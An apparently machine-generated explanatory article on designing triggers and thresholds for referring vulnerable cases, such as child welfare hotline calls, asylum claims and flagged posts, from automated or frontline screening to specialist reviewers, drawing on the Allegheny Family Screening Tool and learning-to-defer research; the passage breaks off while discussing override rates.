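# Routing vulnerable cases from automated screening to specialist human reviewers

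## What it means to refer a case to a specialist

Child abuse hotlines, asylum offices and online platforms receive far more cases than trained experts can examine. Software or generalist staff handle every case first and refer some of them, which means passing them to people with more training, authority or time. Designers of such a system have to decide which cases to refer, how soon a specialist sees them, and how to find cases that should have been referred but weren't. The people with the most at stake, such as a three-year-old or a torture survivor who cannot talk about what happened, are often poorly placed to ask for a specialist themselves.

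### One call in Pittsburgh

In November 2016, a preschool teacher called the child abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A three-year-old girl had told him about a man bleeding and shaking on the floor of her home, and he had seen on the news that her mother's boyfriend had died there of an overdose. *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?* (Hurley, 2018) describes how the call screener, Timothy Byrne, searched the county's database and found allegations against the family going back to 2008, including domestic violence and medical neglect. Investigators had substantiated none of them. The new allegation did not meet the legal minimum for sending a caseworker. Byrne had at most an hour to decide, and screeners usually took half that.

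Byrne entered "Low risk" and "No safety threat", according to *Can an algorithm tell when kids are in danger?*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of Hurley's story. On his judgment alone, the call would probably have ended there. But since that August the county had run every call through the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that turns county records into a risk score from 1 to 20. This family scored 19, so Byrne and his supervisor sent the case for investigation instead, which meant a caseworker had to see the children within 24 hours.

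The visit looked like a mistake at first. The caseworker, Emily Lankes, found no beds in the home, but there was food in the refrigerator and the children reported no worries. The mother said she was off drugs and in treatment. It took Lankes two months and seven calls to the treatment centre to learn that the mother had failed her last three drug tests. The county then got an emergency order from a judge and removed the children.

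A case that a journalist picked out is weak evidence about how well the tool works, but this one is a good guide to the parts of a referral system because it includes nearly all of them.

### The stages of a referral system

The first stage is **intake**, when someone takes down the facts, and it can already involve sorting. When no screener is free at the Illinois hotline, a message-taker notes a few details, ranks the call by urgency and puts it on a call-back list. Calls from children never go on this list. *Child Abuse and Neglect Hotline Review* (Fuller and Lee, 2019) reports that screeners took only 39 percent of calls as they came in during fiscal 2019.

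**Frontline handling** comes next. The frontline is the software or generalist staff that handle every case first, here Byrne and the screening tool. Each case also has a default, which is what happens if nobody acts. For an allegation below the legal minimum, the default was to close it.

A **trigger** is the condition that causes a referral. It may be a fact about the person, a request, or a score above a threshold. In Pittsburgh the trigger was the score, though people still had to act on it. An **override** is a human decision that departs from the default or from the software's recommendation. If Byrne had closed the case despite the score of 19, he would have overridden the tool.

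The referred case then waits in a queue. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies a county where most calls wait for a team of about five social workers that meets the next weekday morning. The team decides whether to send an investigator, so a case can pass through two referrals before anyone visits the family. Florida doesn't allow a wait at this point, because the hotline counsellor must make the screening decision before closing the call (Florida Department of Children and Families, *Screening Decisions and Response Time for Child Intakes*, 2023).

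The next step is the **specialist decision**, made by a reviewer who has training, authority and time that the frontline lacks for a given kind of case. The term is relative. Illinois hotline workers hold degrees in social work or a related field, and many people would call them specialists, but they lack the authority and time to visit a family's home. The hotline expected each worker to complete 1.9 intakes an hour, which most of the workers Fuller and Lee interviewed thought unrealistic.

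**Feedback** is the last stage and often the weakest. Illinois supervisors score a randomly chosen intake as part of each worker's evaluation, which shows whether the worker followed procedure but not what happened to the child. Specialists can report back only on the cases that reach them. Grimon and Mills note that when the agency closes a case at the hotline, the family often never learns that anyone reported it. A wrong closure may therefore go unnoticed until somebody calls again.

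Child welfare agencies either screen in a report, which means sending it for investigation, or screen it out, which means closing it without one. American agencies also use "referral" to mean the incoming allegation, which is different from the transfer of a case to a specialist.

### Vulnerability, risk, difficulty and uncertainty

A case is vulnerable if ordinary handling is likely to leave the person seriously harmed or unable to take part fairly. Designers of referral systems can easily confuse vulnerability with three other properties, but each of the four can occur alone. The following cases are invented.

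Vulnerability is a characteristic of the person, so an applicant can be vulnerable even when her file looks routine. For example, a torture survivor applies for asylum with her papers in order, the law on her country settled, and safe housing. The software classifies her file as routine with full confidence. But in the interview, she cannot put the events in order or bear to describe them. An officer who treats her like any other applicant will write down a muddled account and may disbelieve it.

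Risk concerns what is likely to happen, how bad it would be and how soon. Suppose a healthy, articulate adult finds a post that gives her home address and the hour when its writer will come to kill her. She needs someone to act fast, even though she could take part in any procedure without help, the rule against such posts is clear, and the software recognises the threat with near certainty.

A case is difficult when competent people who have all the facts would still struggle with it or disagree. Silver's *Hard Questions*, an account of content review at Facebook, gives the example of a racial slur that one person uses as hate speech and another as self-empowerment. The case would still be difficult if nobody were in danger, the poster could argue on his own behalf, and the software labeled the post hate speech with 99 percent confidence. That confidence may only reflect training data in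 which the word appeared mostly in hateful posts.

Uncertainty here means the software's difficulty in classifying a case. For example, if a clerk scans a change-of-address letter crookedly, the program might rate two categories as equally likely, even though any employee could sort the letter in five seconds.

A system that refers a case only when the software's confidence is low sends the crooked letter to a specialist but does not refer the torture survivor. It deletes the threatening post without telling anyone who could protect the woman. Distinguishing the four properties matters in practice because they call for different responses, and a measure of one is a poor substitute for a measure of another.

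A middling score can also be mistaken for a sign that the model is uncertain. A 10 on Allegheny's scale means middling risk, and the model may assign it with high confidence. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the county meant the score to help workers identify high-risk families when the call itself didn't give them enough information. Byrne's "No safety threat" and the tool's 19 could both have been right, since he was judging immediate danger, while the tool estimates the likelihood of harm within two years, as Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* explains.

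Even a perfect measure of risk would not show whether a referral would help. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which teams could consult a similar risk score for some families and not for others. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 21 percent lower in the group with the score, but teams did not investigate more families in that group overall, or more of the children with high scores. One explanation the researchers offer is that workers looked for families in which a visit would make a difference. A family can be at high risk and gain little from another investigation. The improvement was concentrated in the more complex cases, including those where workers had expressed doubt, which suggests that reviewers should consider a case's difficulty as well as its risk.

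### Missed cases and needless referrals

A referral system fails when the frontline does not refer a vulnerable case (a missed case) or refers a case that did not need a specialist (a needless referral).

A missed case harms the person left without help. In June 2011 two brothers aged seven and four died after a fire near Pittsburgh while their mother, who had left them alone, was at work. According to the Irish Examiner reprint, the county had received many calls about the family and had screened out every one. Hurley reports 18 calls to the county between 2010 and 2014 in which a child later died or was gravely injured through parental maltreatment, and screeners had closed eight of them. Grimon and Mills calculate that in California most children whom investigators confirmed as victims for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Some of those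 earlier closures were surely reasonable, because a family's circumstances can get worse between reports.

A needless referral harms the family first. In June 2026 an anonymous caller made a false report about Pete Buttigieg, the former US transportation secretary. By his account in NPR's *Pete Buttigieg and his kids subject to CPS, police investigation* (2026), a police officer and a child protection worker came to his home in Michigan. His four-year-old twins had to sit through forensic interviews with no family present, and he could not be alone with them until the interviews were over, so they spent the night with their grandparents.

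People disagree about whether the agency erred. DiCosimo (2026), in *Michigan AG investigating false report against Buttigieg*, reports that a spokesperson for Michigan's attorney general, whose office is investigating the false report, said common sense should have exposed it before the separation. Font and Putnam-Hornstein (2026) defend the agency in *An anonymous abuse report targeted Buttigieg, but Michigan CPS did its job*, asking how any rule that would have spared this family would affect the investigation of real abuse. (Putnam-Hornstein helped develop the Allegheny tool.) The main question is what a screener could have known without a visit. A referral based on a false report is not necessarily needless, because someone has to establish that the report is false, and sometimes that requires a visit.

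Needless referrals also hurt other families. Investigators have limited hours, so an unnecessary visit delays a visit to a family that needs one.

Nobody knows how common needless referrals are. American hotlines received an estimated 4.365 million allegations in fiscal 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent of them, down from 57.6 percent in 2017. These federal figures are reported in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog post that examines how states produce them. Of the children who then received an investigation or a milder "alternative response", agencies found 15.8 percent to be victims. Children's Rights' *Pete Buttigieg’s Darkest Hours Reveal a Hidden Reality of Child Welfare Investigations*, an advocacy article, notes that over 80 percent of investigations do not confirm the allegation, and argues that agencies investigate too many families. They may, but the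 percentage doesn't prove it. In the federal count, 13.9 percent of the children were on the alternative track, which never ends in a finding, and another 11.8 percent were not the subject of any allegation. Investigators also make mistakes, and Child Welfare Monitor cites research in which a report to the hotline predicted future reports almost as well as a confirmed one did.

If the available information stays the same, reducing one of the two errors increases the other. A lower threshold catches more vulnerable cases but also sends more families through unnecessary investigations. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) treats a missed case as the more serious error in child welfare, because it can end in a death. But a system that sorts cases badly makes both errors at once. Hurley reports that when the designers of the Allegheny tool looked back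 at decisions from before its introduction, they found that screeners had sent 48 percent of the lowest-risk families for investigation and closed the cases of 27 percent of the highest-risk ones. These risk levels are the model's own estimates, but an agency in that position still has room to reduce both errors before it has to choose between them.

### Referral as help and as scrutiny

Needless referrals matter partly because specialists can harm the people they are meant to help. Kelley Fong, a sociologist, observed child protection investigations in Connecticut and interviewed about 100 of the people involved. She writes in *The Tool We Have* that the teachers, nurses and police officers who made reports usually wanted help for the family and did not want the children removed, but the agency that responded had the power to take them away. One mother, reported for using marijuana while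 pregnant, later suspected that she had postpartum depression and hid it from her healthcare providers in case they thought she would hurt the baby. Human Rights Watch describes unannounced visits to homes and schools, and body checks of children.

Investigations also protect children. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025), in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, studied a system in which a score above a threshold sends a family to investigation by default. Children just above the threshold should closely resemble those just below it, so a sudden difference in their outcomes suggests that investigation caused it. Those just above had fewer injuries and more preventive care over the next two months. Their parents were also more likely to go to jail. This is good evidence that investigation helps children near the threshold, but it provides little evidence about families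 far below it. Injury counts also would not show whether a mother had stopped confiding in her doctor.

Referral can both help and harm people in other settings too. A platform that alerts the police to a suicidal post may save the writer's life, but it may also bring armed officers to the door of someone frightened and confused. An asylum applicant who leaves a fast procedure gains time to gather evidence but waits longer for an answer. How readily a system should refer people therefore depends on the harm the specialist may cause them as well as the help they may receive.

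### Three fields of evidence

In **child welfare screening**, the frontline is the hotline worker, who in some places sees a risk score on the screen. The specialist is the investigator who visits the family, or the team that decides whether to send one. Referral brings the family both help and scrutiny from the same person, often in the same visit. This field has the strongest evidence of the three, including the randomised trial and the threshold study.

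In **asylum procedures**, the frontline is the registration staff and caseworkers who process ordinary claims, many of them in an accelerated procedure with shorter time limits than the regular one. The specialist may be an officer trained to interview traumatised people, or a doctor or psychologist. Belgium's asylum office, the CGRS, aims to identify applicants with special procedural needs as soon as possible so that it can support them. It traces vulnerability to personal characteristics such as age and gender, and to events in the country of origin or on the journey. Referral mostly helps these applicants, but it causes delay. Identifying them has become more important because EU rules in force from June 12, 2026 make wider use of the accelerated procedure.

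In **content moderation**, software and general reviewers handle cases first. In 2018 Silver, then a Facebook vice president, described how the company automatically routed each report, by language or type of violation, to a team with the relevant training, which could escalate it to subject matter experts. Referral usually brings scrutiny to the person who posted. It may also bring help to someone else, such as the target of a threat. When a post suggests suicide, the person who posted is also the one who needs help.

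## Choosing what triggers a referral

Designers of a referral system can choose among six kinds of trigger. Each relies on different information, so each misses different people.

### Six kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed category. An asylum office might refer every unaccompanied child, whatever else the file contains. This requires no prediction, and even a tired worker can apply the rule correctly. Illinois uses such a rule to keep calls from children off its call-back list. But the rule depends on accurate records. If a clerk enters a 17-year-old's age as 18, it won't trigger a referral. It also misses anyone who is vulnerable for a reason not on the list. Some designers apply fixed rules to the software's own failures. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes that a missing critical field, a timeout or an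 unfamiliar type of document should always send a file to a person.

A score threshold, like the one in Allegheny County, can trigger a referral based on many weak signs, none of which would justify one alone. But the score depends on the county's records, so a family that has just moved there may score low only because the county has no history on it.

Language models can now look for signs of vulnerability in free text as well. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) tested a model on 2,977 incident logs from a UK police force. It labelled each passage five times for mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. The labels varied between runs, and the combined labels showed more vulnerability than human reviewers found. After statistical correction, the researchers could estimate how common each problem was,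 with mental ill health, for example, appearing in about one in five incidents. But the model's errors on individual logs remained frequent and unpredictable, and a referral trigger has to work on individual cases. The researchers used a small model because the data could not leave a secure computer, and a stronger one might do better.

A low-confidence trigger refers a case when the software cannot classify it with enough certainty. It is easy to add because most classifiers already produce a number that can serve as a measure of confidence. But it misses cases that the software classifies wrongly with high confidence.

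People can also trigger a referral themselves, by disclosing what happened to them or by asking for a specialist. They often know things that aren't in their files. This trigger fails people who don't know that specialists exist, who can't talk about what happened, or who fear the consequences, like the Connecticut mother who hid her suspected depression.

Workers can notice warning signs that the person does not mention, such as a long silence or a husband who answers every question. The trial by Grimon and Mills gives some reason to take workers' concerns seriously. But whether a worker becomes concerned also depends on their training and on how many calls are waiting. Relins and Birks note that the markers police staff enter by hand are incomplete and that practice varies between forces.

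The last kind of trigger is random selection. The office sends a few cases to specialists by lottery, including cases that no other trigger picked out, to learn what the other triggers miss. Very few of these cases will need a specialist.

### An office with 10,000 cases a month

A hypothetical office handles 10,000 cases a month, of which 200 are vulnerable. Its trigger catches 80 percent of the vulnerable cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

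The trigger therefore refers 160 of the 200 vulnerable cases and misses 40. It also refers 5 percent of the other 9,800 cases, which is 490. Specialists receive 650 cases a month, of which 160, or about 25 percent, are vulnerable.

Three in four referrals are needless, even though the trigger wrongly refers only one ordinary case in 20, because ordinary cases outnumber vulnerable ones by 49 to 1. A referred case is still more than 50 times as likely to be vulnerable as one of the 9,350 that stay with the frontline, where about one in 234 is vulnerable. Specialists may nonetheless conclude that the trigger is useless, because most of the referrals they see are needless.

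### When a referral is worth its cost

Whether 490 needless referrals are too many depends on what a review costs and what it prevents. Let *p* be the probability that a case is a true one, meaning that a specialist would prevent harm. Let *B* be the harm prevented in a true case and *c* the cost of a review. Referring the case prevents *p* × *B* on average. It costs *c* whether or not the case turns out to be true. The office should therefore refer when

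*p* × *B* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / *B*.

If a review prevents harm in a true case that is 20 times the burden of the review, the office should refer every case with a probability above 1/20, or 5 percent. At exactly 5 percent, 19 of every 20 referrals are needless, and the harm prevented equals the total burden of the reviews. That burden has to include the harms of a needless referral as well as the reviewer's time.

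Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's classic formula, under which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The office pays for a review in true cases too, so its net benefit in a true case is 20 − 1 = 19, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 19), again 5 percent. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* interprets a 5 percent threshold the same way, as meaning that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone needlessly.

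Any threshold implies such a ratio, even if nobody chose it. An office that refers cases only above 50 percent treats the harm prevented in a true case as worth two reviews. *Decision curve analysis revisited* points out that the ratio is usually subjective and differs between clinicians and between patients. Managers who pay for reviews and applicants who need them are likely to disagree about it too, which is a good reason to write the number down.

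The office can use the rule to compare its current threshold with a stricter and a looser one. The error rates below are assumptions.

| Threshold | Vulnerable cases caught | Other cases wrongly flagged | Referrals | True cases among them | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 60% | 1% | 218 | 120 (55%) | 80 |
| Current | 80% | 5% | 650 | 160 (25%) | 40 |
| Looser | 95% | 20% | 2,150 | 190 (9%) | 10 |

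Loosening the threshold is justified if at least 5 percent of the added referrals are vulnerable people. Moving from the stricter threshold to the current one adds 432 referrals and finds 40 more vulnerable people, or 9 percent, so the change is worth making. Moving from the current threshold to the looser one adds 1,500 referrals and finds 30 more, or 2 percent, which is too few to justify it.

The 5 percent test applies to the cases that a change would add, not to the average across all referrals. Under the looser threshold 9 percent of all referrals are true, but that figure includes the easy cases that the stricter thresholds had already caught, so it doesn't show that the looser threshold passes. Loosening the threshold would be justified only if preventing the harm in a true case were worth more than 50 reviews. Some agencies might reasonably decide that it is when a missed case can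 mean a child's death.

The same test works for triggers that have no score. A fixed category is worth referring if more than 5 percent of its members are true cases, unless the office has an easy way to tell the true cases from the rest. Only 0.4 percent of unreferred cases are true cases, far below that threshold, so the office has to justify selecting from them at random by what it learns.

### Gain from review and level of risk

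The rule ranks cases by the expected harm a specialist would prevent, minus the cost of review. Many agencies instead rank cases by risk, the likelihood of a bad outcome if nobody acts. The two rankings agree only if specialists can prevent about the same share of the harm in every case.

Suppose one child has a 40 percent risk of serious harm, but caseworkers already visit the family every week, and another investigation would reduce the risk by only a tenth, or 4 percentage points. A second child has a 15 percent risk, but no caseworker has ever visited the home, and an investigation would remove 60 percent of that risk, or 9 points. Ranking the children by how much an investigation would reduce their risk, rather than by the risk itself, would put the second child first.

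Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a threshold for models that predict the bad outcome itself. It equals the harm of treatment divided by the share of the risk that treatment removes. If the burden of a review is considered as bad as a 3-percentage-point increase in the risk of serious harm, the first child's threshold is 3/0.1, or 30 percent, and the second child's is 3/0.6, or 5 percent. Both children qualify, but if there is time for only one review, it should go to the second.

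Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested the idea on answers from AI systems. To calculate the value of reviewing an answer, they multiplied the risk that it was wrong by how easily a reviewer could correct it and how much the error mattered, then divided by the cost of review. Their test set had 720 answers, half of them wrong, and reviewers could check one answer in five. Ranking by value and ranking by risk alone sent reviewers almost the same number of wrong answers. But the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the errors chosen by value, compared with 43 of those chosen by risk.

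The researchers planted the errors and set how easy each type was to correct, so the experiment illustrates the principle but does not show how large the benefit would be in a real office. The value ranking never selected answers that overstated the scope of a finding, because such errors are hard to repair. When the researchers weighted errors by severity, the value ranking left more unreviewed error than the risk ranking did. An office that ranks people by how much they would gain from review could likewise fail to refer those who are hardest to help.

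The other difficulty is measuring how much people would gain from help. Old records of people who received no help are enough to estimate risk, but estimating gain also requires knowing what would have happened to the same people with help. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared targeting by risk with targeting by gain, using data from five randomised trials. The trials covered grants to poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but benefits varied widely in ways that risk did not explain.

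Sharma and Wilder found that choosing people by estimated benefit did much better than choosing them by risk when their model had partial access to the outcomes in advance, which let it estimate benefits accurately. This usually held even for a policymaker who put extra weight on helping the worst off. Without that access, most of the trials had too little data for accurate estimates. No real office has that access, so the result shows what an office could achieve with better data but gives little support for switching from risk to benefit now.

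There is also a moral case for ranking by risk, since it can match common intuitions about who deserves help (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). An office without trial data will probably have to start from risk anyway, but it can ask its specialists in which cases their reviews change nothing and correct the ranking for those cases.

### From low confidence to learning to defer

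Computer scientists started instead from the software's own mistakes. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a program that may decline to classify an item. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it in modern terms. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of *c*, which is less than one half. The program should decline whenever its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. If *c* is 0.2, it answers only when that probability is above 80 percent. On a yes-or-no question, it declines when the probability of "yes" lies between 20 and 80 percent.

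Chow's rule can look like the referral rule, but the two differ on the cases most likely to be vulnerable. If declining to label a case is treated as a twentieth as bad as an error, the program declines when the probability of vulnerability is between 5 and 95 percent, and the lower limit matches the office's threshold. Above 95 percent, the program labels the case "vulnerable" and nobody refers it. That makes sense if the only task is to attach the right label, but in the office a person who is almost certainly vulnerable still needs the specialist.

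Chow's rule also sets a fixed penalty for declining, which assumes that every reviewer is equally good at every case. Lonkar's design accounts for the reviewer's mistakes. Let *q* be the software's confidence, *r* the reviewer's error rate, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of a review. The expected loss is (1 − *q*) × *L* if the office accepts the software's answer and *r* × *L* + *c* if it sends the case to review. Review is therefore worthwhile only when *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. With a reviewer who errs 4 percent of the time, a review cost of 1 and a loss of 20, the office should review answers below 91 percent confidence. If the loss is only 4, the threshold drops to 71 percent. A single confidence threshold for every kind of case is therefore wrong for most of them. Lonkar derives the rule theoretically but does not test it.

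Reviewers also do better on some cases than on others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a program that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A low-confidence trigger would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the program's uncertain answer. They proposed "learning to defer", in which developers train the program on the performance of the whole system, including the reviewer. They proved that this method reduces to a low-confidence trigger when the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case.

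In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed that, if the only goal is to minimize errors, a program should refer a case whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. For example, the program should keep a case if it has a 70 percent chance of being right and the specialist has a 60 percent chance, but should refer a case even at 90 percent if the specialist's chance is 97 percent.

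They also showed why developers should train the program and the referral rule together. In their example, cases fall into two groups, and the expert judges the larger group perfectly. A simple program trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on both. If developers train it together with the referral rule, the larger group can go to the expert and the program can be fitted to the smaller one.

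This is a better account of referral than Chow's, but applying it requires data that few offices have. To learn when specialists are right, developers need the specialists' past decisions and the correct answers, which often never become known in child welfare and asylum cases. Specialists also offer more than accuracy. A trained interviewer may reach the same decision as the software and still spare the applicant a harmful interview.

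### Limited budgets and several experts

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) studies how to divide cases when each person or program can take only a fixed share. With one program and one expert, the best policy gives the expert the cases in which the expert's advantage over the program is largest, until the expert's share is full. With several experts, each case goes to the one with the highest expected performance after subtracting a "shadow price", which is higher for experts whose time is in greater demand. A doctor who can document torture should therefore receive only the cases in which her advantage over a trained interviewer is large, even if she is at least slightly better at every kind of case.

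If specialists in the invented office could review only 400 cases a month, the office would have to raise its threshold above 5 percent until referrals fell to 400. Some of the cases then left with the frontline would still be worth the normal cost of a specialist review. Counting them would show managers the effect of the specialist shortage.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, make the threshold depend on the length of the queue as well. They also address a problem for any office that learns from its own referrals. The system finds out whether the software was right only when an expert reviews the case. If the first few reviews at some confidence level happen to confirm the software's answers, the system may stop referring such cases and never correct its overestimate of the software's accuracy. Their algorithm assumes the lowest plausible accuracy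 until enough reviews have come back, so it refers more cases at the start. The method assumes that experts are always right. The researchers tested it on mathematics and medical exam questions, where that assumption is safer than in an asylum interview.

Two other papers train such systems with fewer expert answers. The usual training methods need every expert's answer to every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) asks at most one expert about each example and reaches the same accuracy with less than 40 percent of the usual queries, though this does not reduce live referrals. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) adapts a system to a new expert from a small sample of that person's past decisions, which would help offices with high staff turnover. The experts in that study were simulated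 to be always right on some categories of image and always wrong on the others, whereas real specialists' weaknesses are less clear-cut.

### Confident mistakes

All of these methods depend on a usable estimate of how likely the software is to be wrong. That estimate can fail to cover vulnerable people in two ways.

The first is that the confidence may be about a different question, as it was for the torture survivor whose file was routine. Better calibration (a closer match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) would not help her.

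In the second, the software answers the right question incorrectly and with high confidence. Suppose that 120 of the office's 200 vulnerable people have files with no visible sign of trouble, and the software rates each of them "not vulnerable" with at least 95 percent confidence. A trigger that refers everything below 95 percent can catch at most the other 80. To catch the 120 as well, the office would have to raise the threshold so far that it would also refer a large part of its ordinary caseload.

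*Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured this problem in AI answers to financial questions. When reviewers could check 20 percent of the answers, rules that used the model's output, such as its stated confidence, caught between 7 and 25 percent of the confident errors. Random selection would have caught about 20 percent. Tools that read the model's internal states caught 26 to 40 percent, which still left most of the errors undetected.

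Confidence triggers work well in some settings. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies AI systems that grade other systems' answers, points out that a confidence limit can catch most errors if most of them occur at low confidence. An office can check this by sampling known errors and counting how many the software made with more than 90 percent confidence. The sample has to include cases that no trigger referred, or it will miss the confident errors.

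The reason for the uncertainty matters too. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous cases, which fit more than one category, from novel ones, which resemble little or nothing in the training data. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) found that confidence thresholds improved decisions fairly reliably when data were scarce, but did much worse when the world had changed since the data were collected. In a test on film ratings over time, a confidence measure based on the number of past observations was no more reliable than declining to decide cases at random. An asylum office could face the same problem after a coup. It may have thousands of old files from the country, and software that bases confidence on the number of files will give its highest scores to applicants whose situation has just changed.

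Training a second model to recognise "exceptional" cases does not solve this. Doku tried it on the film data, counting a case as exceptional if the first model had got it badly wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the second model scored 0.71 on its training data and about 0.62 on new data.

### Joining triggers with "or"

Every trigger misses some kinds of case, so most offices should use several and refer a case if any one of them fires. Suppose the invented office adds workers' concern to its existing trigger. Workers notice half of the vulnerable people and wrongly worry about 3 percent of the others. If the two triggers err independently, together they catch 90 percent of the vulnerable cases and wrongly flag 7.85 percent of the rest. Referrals rise from 650 to about 949, and missed cases fall from 40 to 20. About 7 percent of the added referrals are vulnerable cases,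 so the second trigger is worth adding if the threshold is 5 percent.

The assumption that the two triggers are independent is generous. If workers notice only vulnerable people whom the software has already flagged, the second trigger finds no more of them but adds as many as 294 needless referrals. The office should judge a trigger by the cases that it alone refers. A mediocre trigger that uses different information, such as a private question about past violence, may be more useful than an accurate one that uses the same file as the software.

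If a referral required both triggers, specialists would receive only about 95 cases, and 80 of those would involve vulnerable people. But the office would miss another 120 vulnerable people.

If any single trigger is enough to refer a case, needless referrals increase as the list of triggers grows. Six independent triggers that each wrongly flag 5 percent of ordinary cases would together flag 26 percent of them, or about 2,600 needless referrals a month in an office with 10,000 ordinary cases. An office that adds a trigger after every scandal and never removes one will eventually have a similar problem. If it can't hire more specialists, it has to tighten the individual thresholds or drop the triggers that add least.

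A simulation of errors in American food assistance payments gives some support for combining methods. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), staff either reviewed only the cases that AI had flagged or also gave unflagged cases ordinary reviews. When the AI flagged 60 percent of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with flags alone and 25 with both methods. With perfect detection, the numbers were 21 and 27. The combined method did better with weak AI than flags alone did with perfect AI, because ordinary review could still find errors in the unflagged cases. However, flagged cases received no ordinary review afterwards, so there was no second check for errors that the first reviewer failed to correct.

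## Score thresholds in child welfare screening

In Allegheny County, a high enough risk score sends a family for investigation by default, unless a supervisor stops it. Researchers have tested similar scores elsewhere in two randomised trials. The results help an agency decide whether a score should set the default or only inform the workers who see it. The trials have not settled whether such scores treat poor and Black families fairly.

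### How the Allegheny tool produces a score

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report that alleges child abuse as the statute defines it. The tool affects only the other reports, which mostly allege neglect and which staff may close without a visit. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that these made up 85 percent of the reports in its sample.

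The model, which does not take race as an input, uses linked county records about the parents, the other adults and children in the home, and the alleged perpetrator. These records cover earlier hotline reports, court cases, time in jail, other county services and the child's birth.

The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports that the county received between 2010 and 2014. It predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether a court would remove the child from home. The county later stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, as its Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The current model estimates only the probability that a judge will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates.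 On its public web page, the county calls this the likelihood of "harm", and much of the dispute over the tool concerns the difference between harm and removal.

The tool sorts its estimates into 20 equal groups, so a score of 20 means the highest-risk 5 percent. Each child in the household gets a score, but the screener sees only the highest one, which gives larger households more chances to reach any given score. If 15 percent of children score 18 or above, a two-child household has a 15 percent chance of reaching 18 if siblings always score the same, and a 28 percent chance if their scores are unrelated. Siblings share most of their family's records, so the true figure is probably closer to 15 percent.

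Predicted risk also rises unevenly from one score to the next. For a Colorado tool from the same developers, which also predicts removal within two years, Grimon and Mills report a predicted chance of removal of under 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. So even at the top score, about half of the children are likely to stay at home. Grimon and Mills also report that, given one child whom a court later removed and one whom it did not, the Allegheny model assigned the higher risk to the removed child 72 percent of the time. Guessing would be right half the time.

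### The default rules

In its 2024 summary, the county described two defaults:

- A score of 18 to 20, with at least one child under 16 in the household, defaults to screen-in.
- A score of 1 to 12, with every child aged 7 or older, defaults to screen-out.

In both situations the screener sees a notice instead of the score. Otherwise the screener sees the score and there is no default, as with a family scoring 15, a family scoring 8 with a four-year-old, or a family scoring 19 whose only child is 17.

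Screeners need a supervisor's explicit approval to override the default and close a high-risk report, but not to override it and send a low-risk report for investigation. The county has therefore made it easier to add a needless investigation than to risk missing a child in danger.

The rules have changed several times. In the first version, the default to investigate applied when the removal score was above 18, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Screeners saw the higher of the removal score and the score for a new report, so they could see a 19 that triggered no default. In November 2018 the county added a default to close reports on families who scored below 10 and whose children were all over 11. At first only 4 percent of reports qualified. In October 2019 the county widened this default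 to scores of up to 12 and children as young as 7.

The 2024 rules are probably still in force. In July 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues published a history of the low-risk default. The last change it lists, from October 2019, matches the county's 2024 description. On its current web page, the county says the tool is in use but does not give the default rules, so the 2024 description is still its latest full account of them.

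### How often staff override the default

The published override rates seem to conflict. According to the county's 2019 summary, between December 2016 and November 2018 staff followed the default in 61 percent of the reports that the tool marked for investigation, which means they overrode it in 39 percent. But the county's 2024 summary cites a 2018 paper by Chouldechova and colleagues in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of these defaults.

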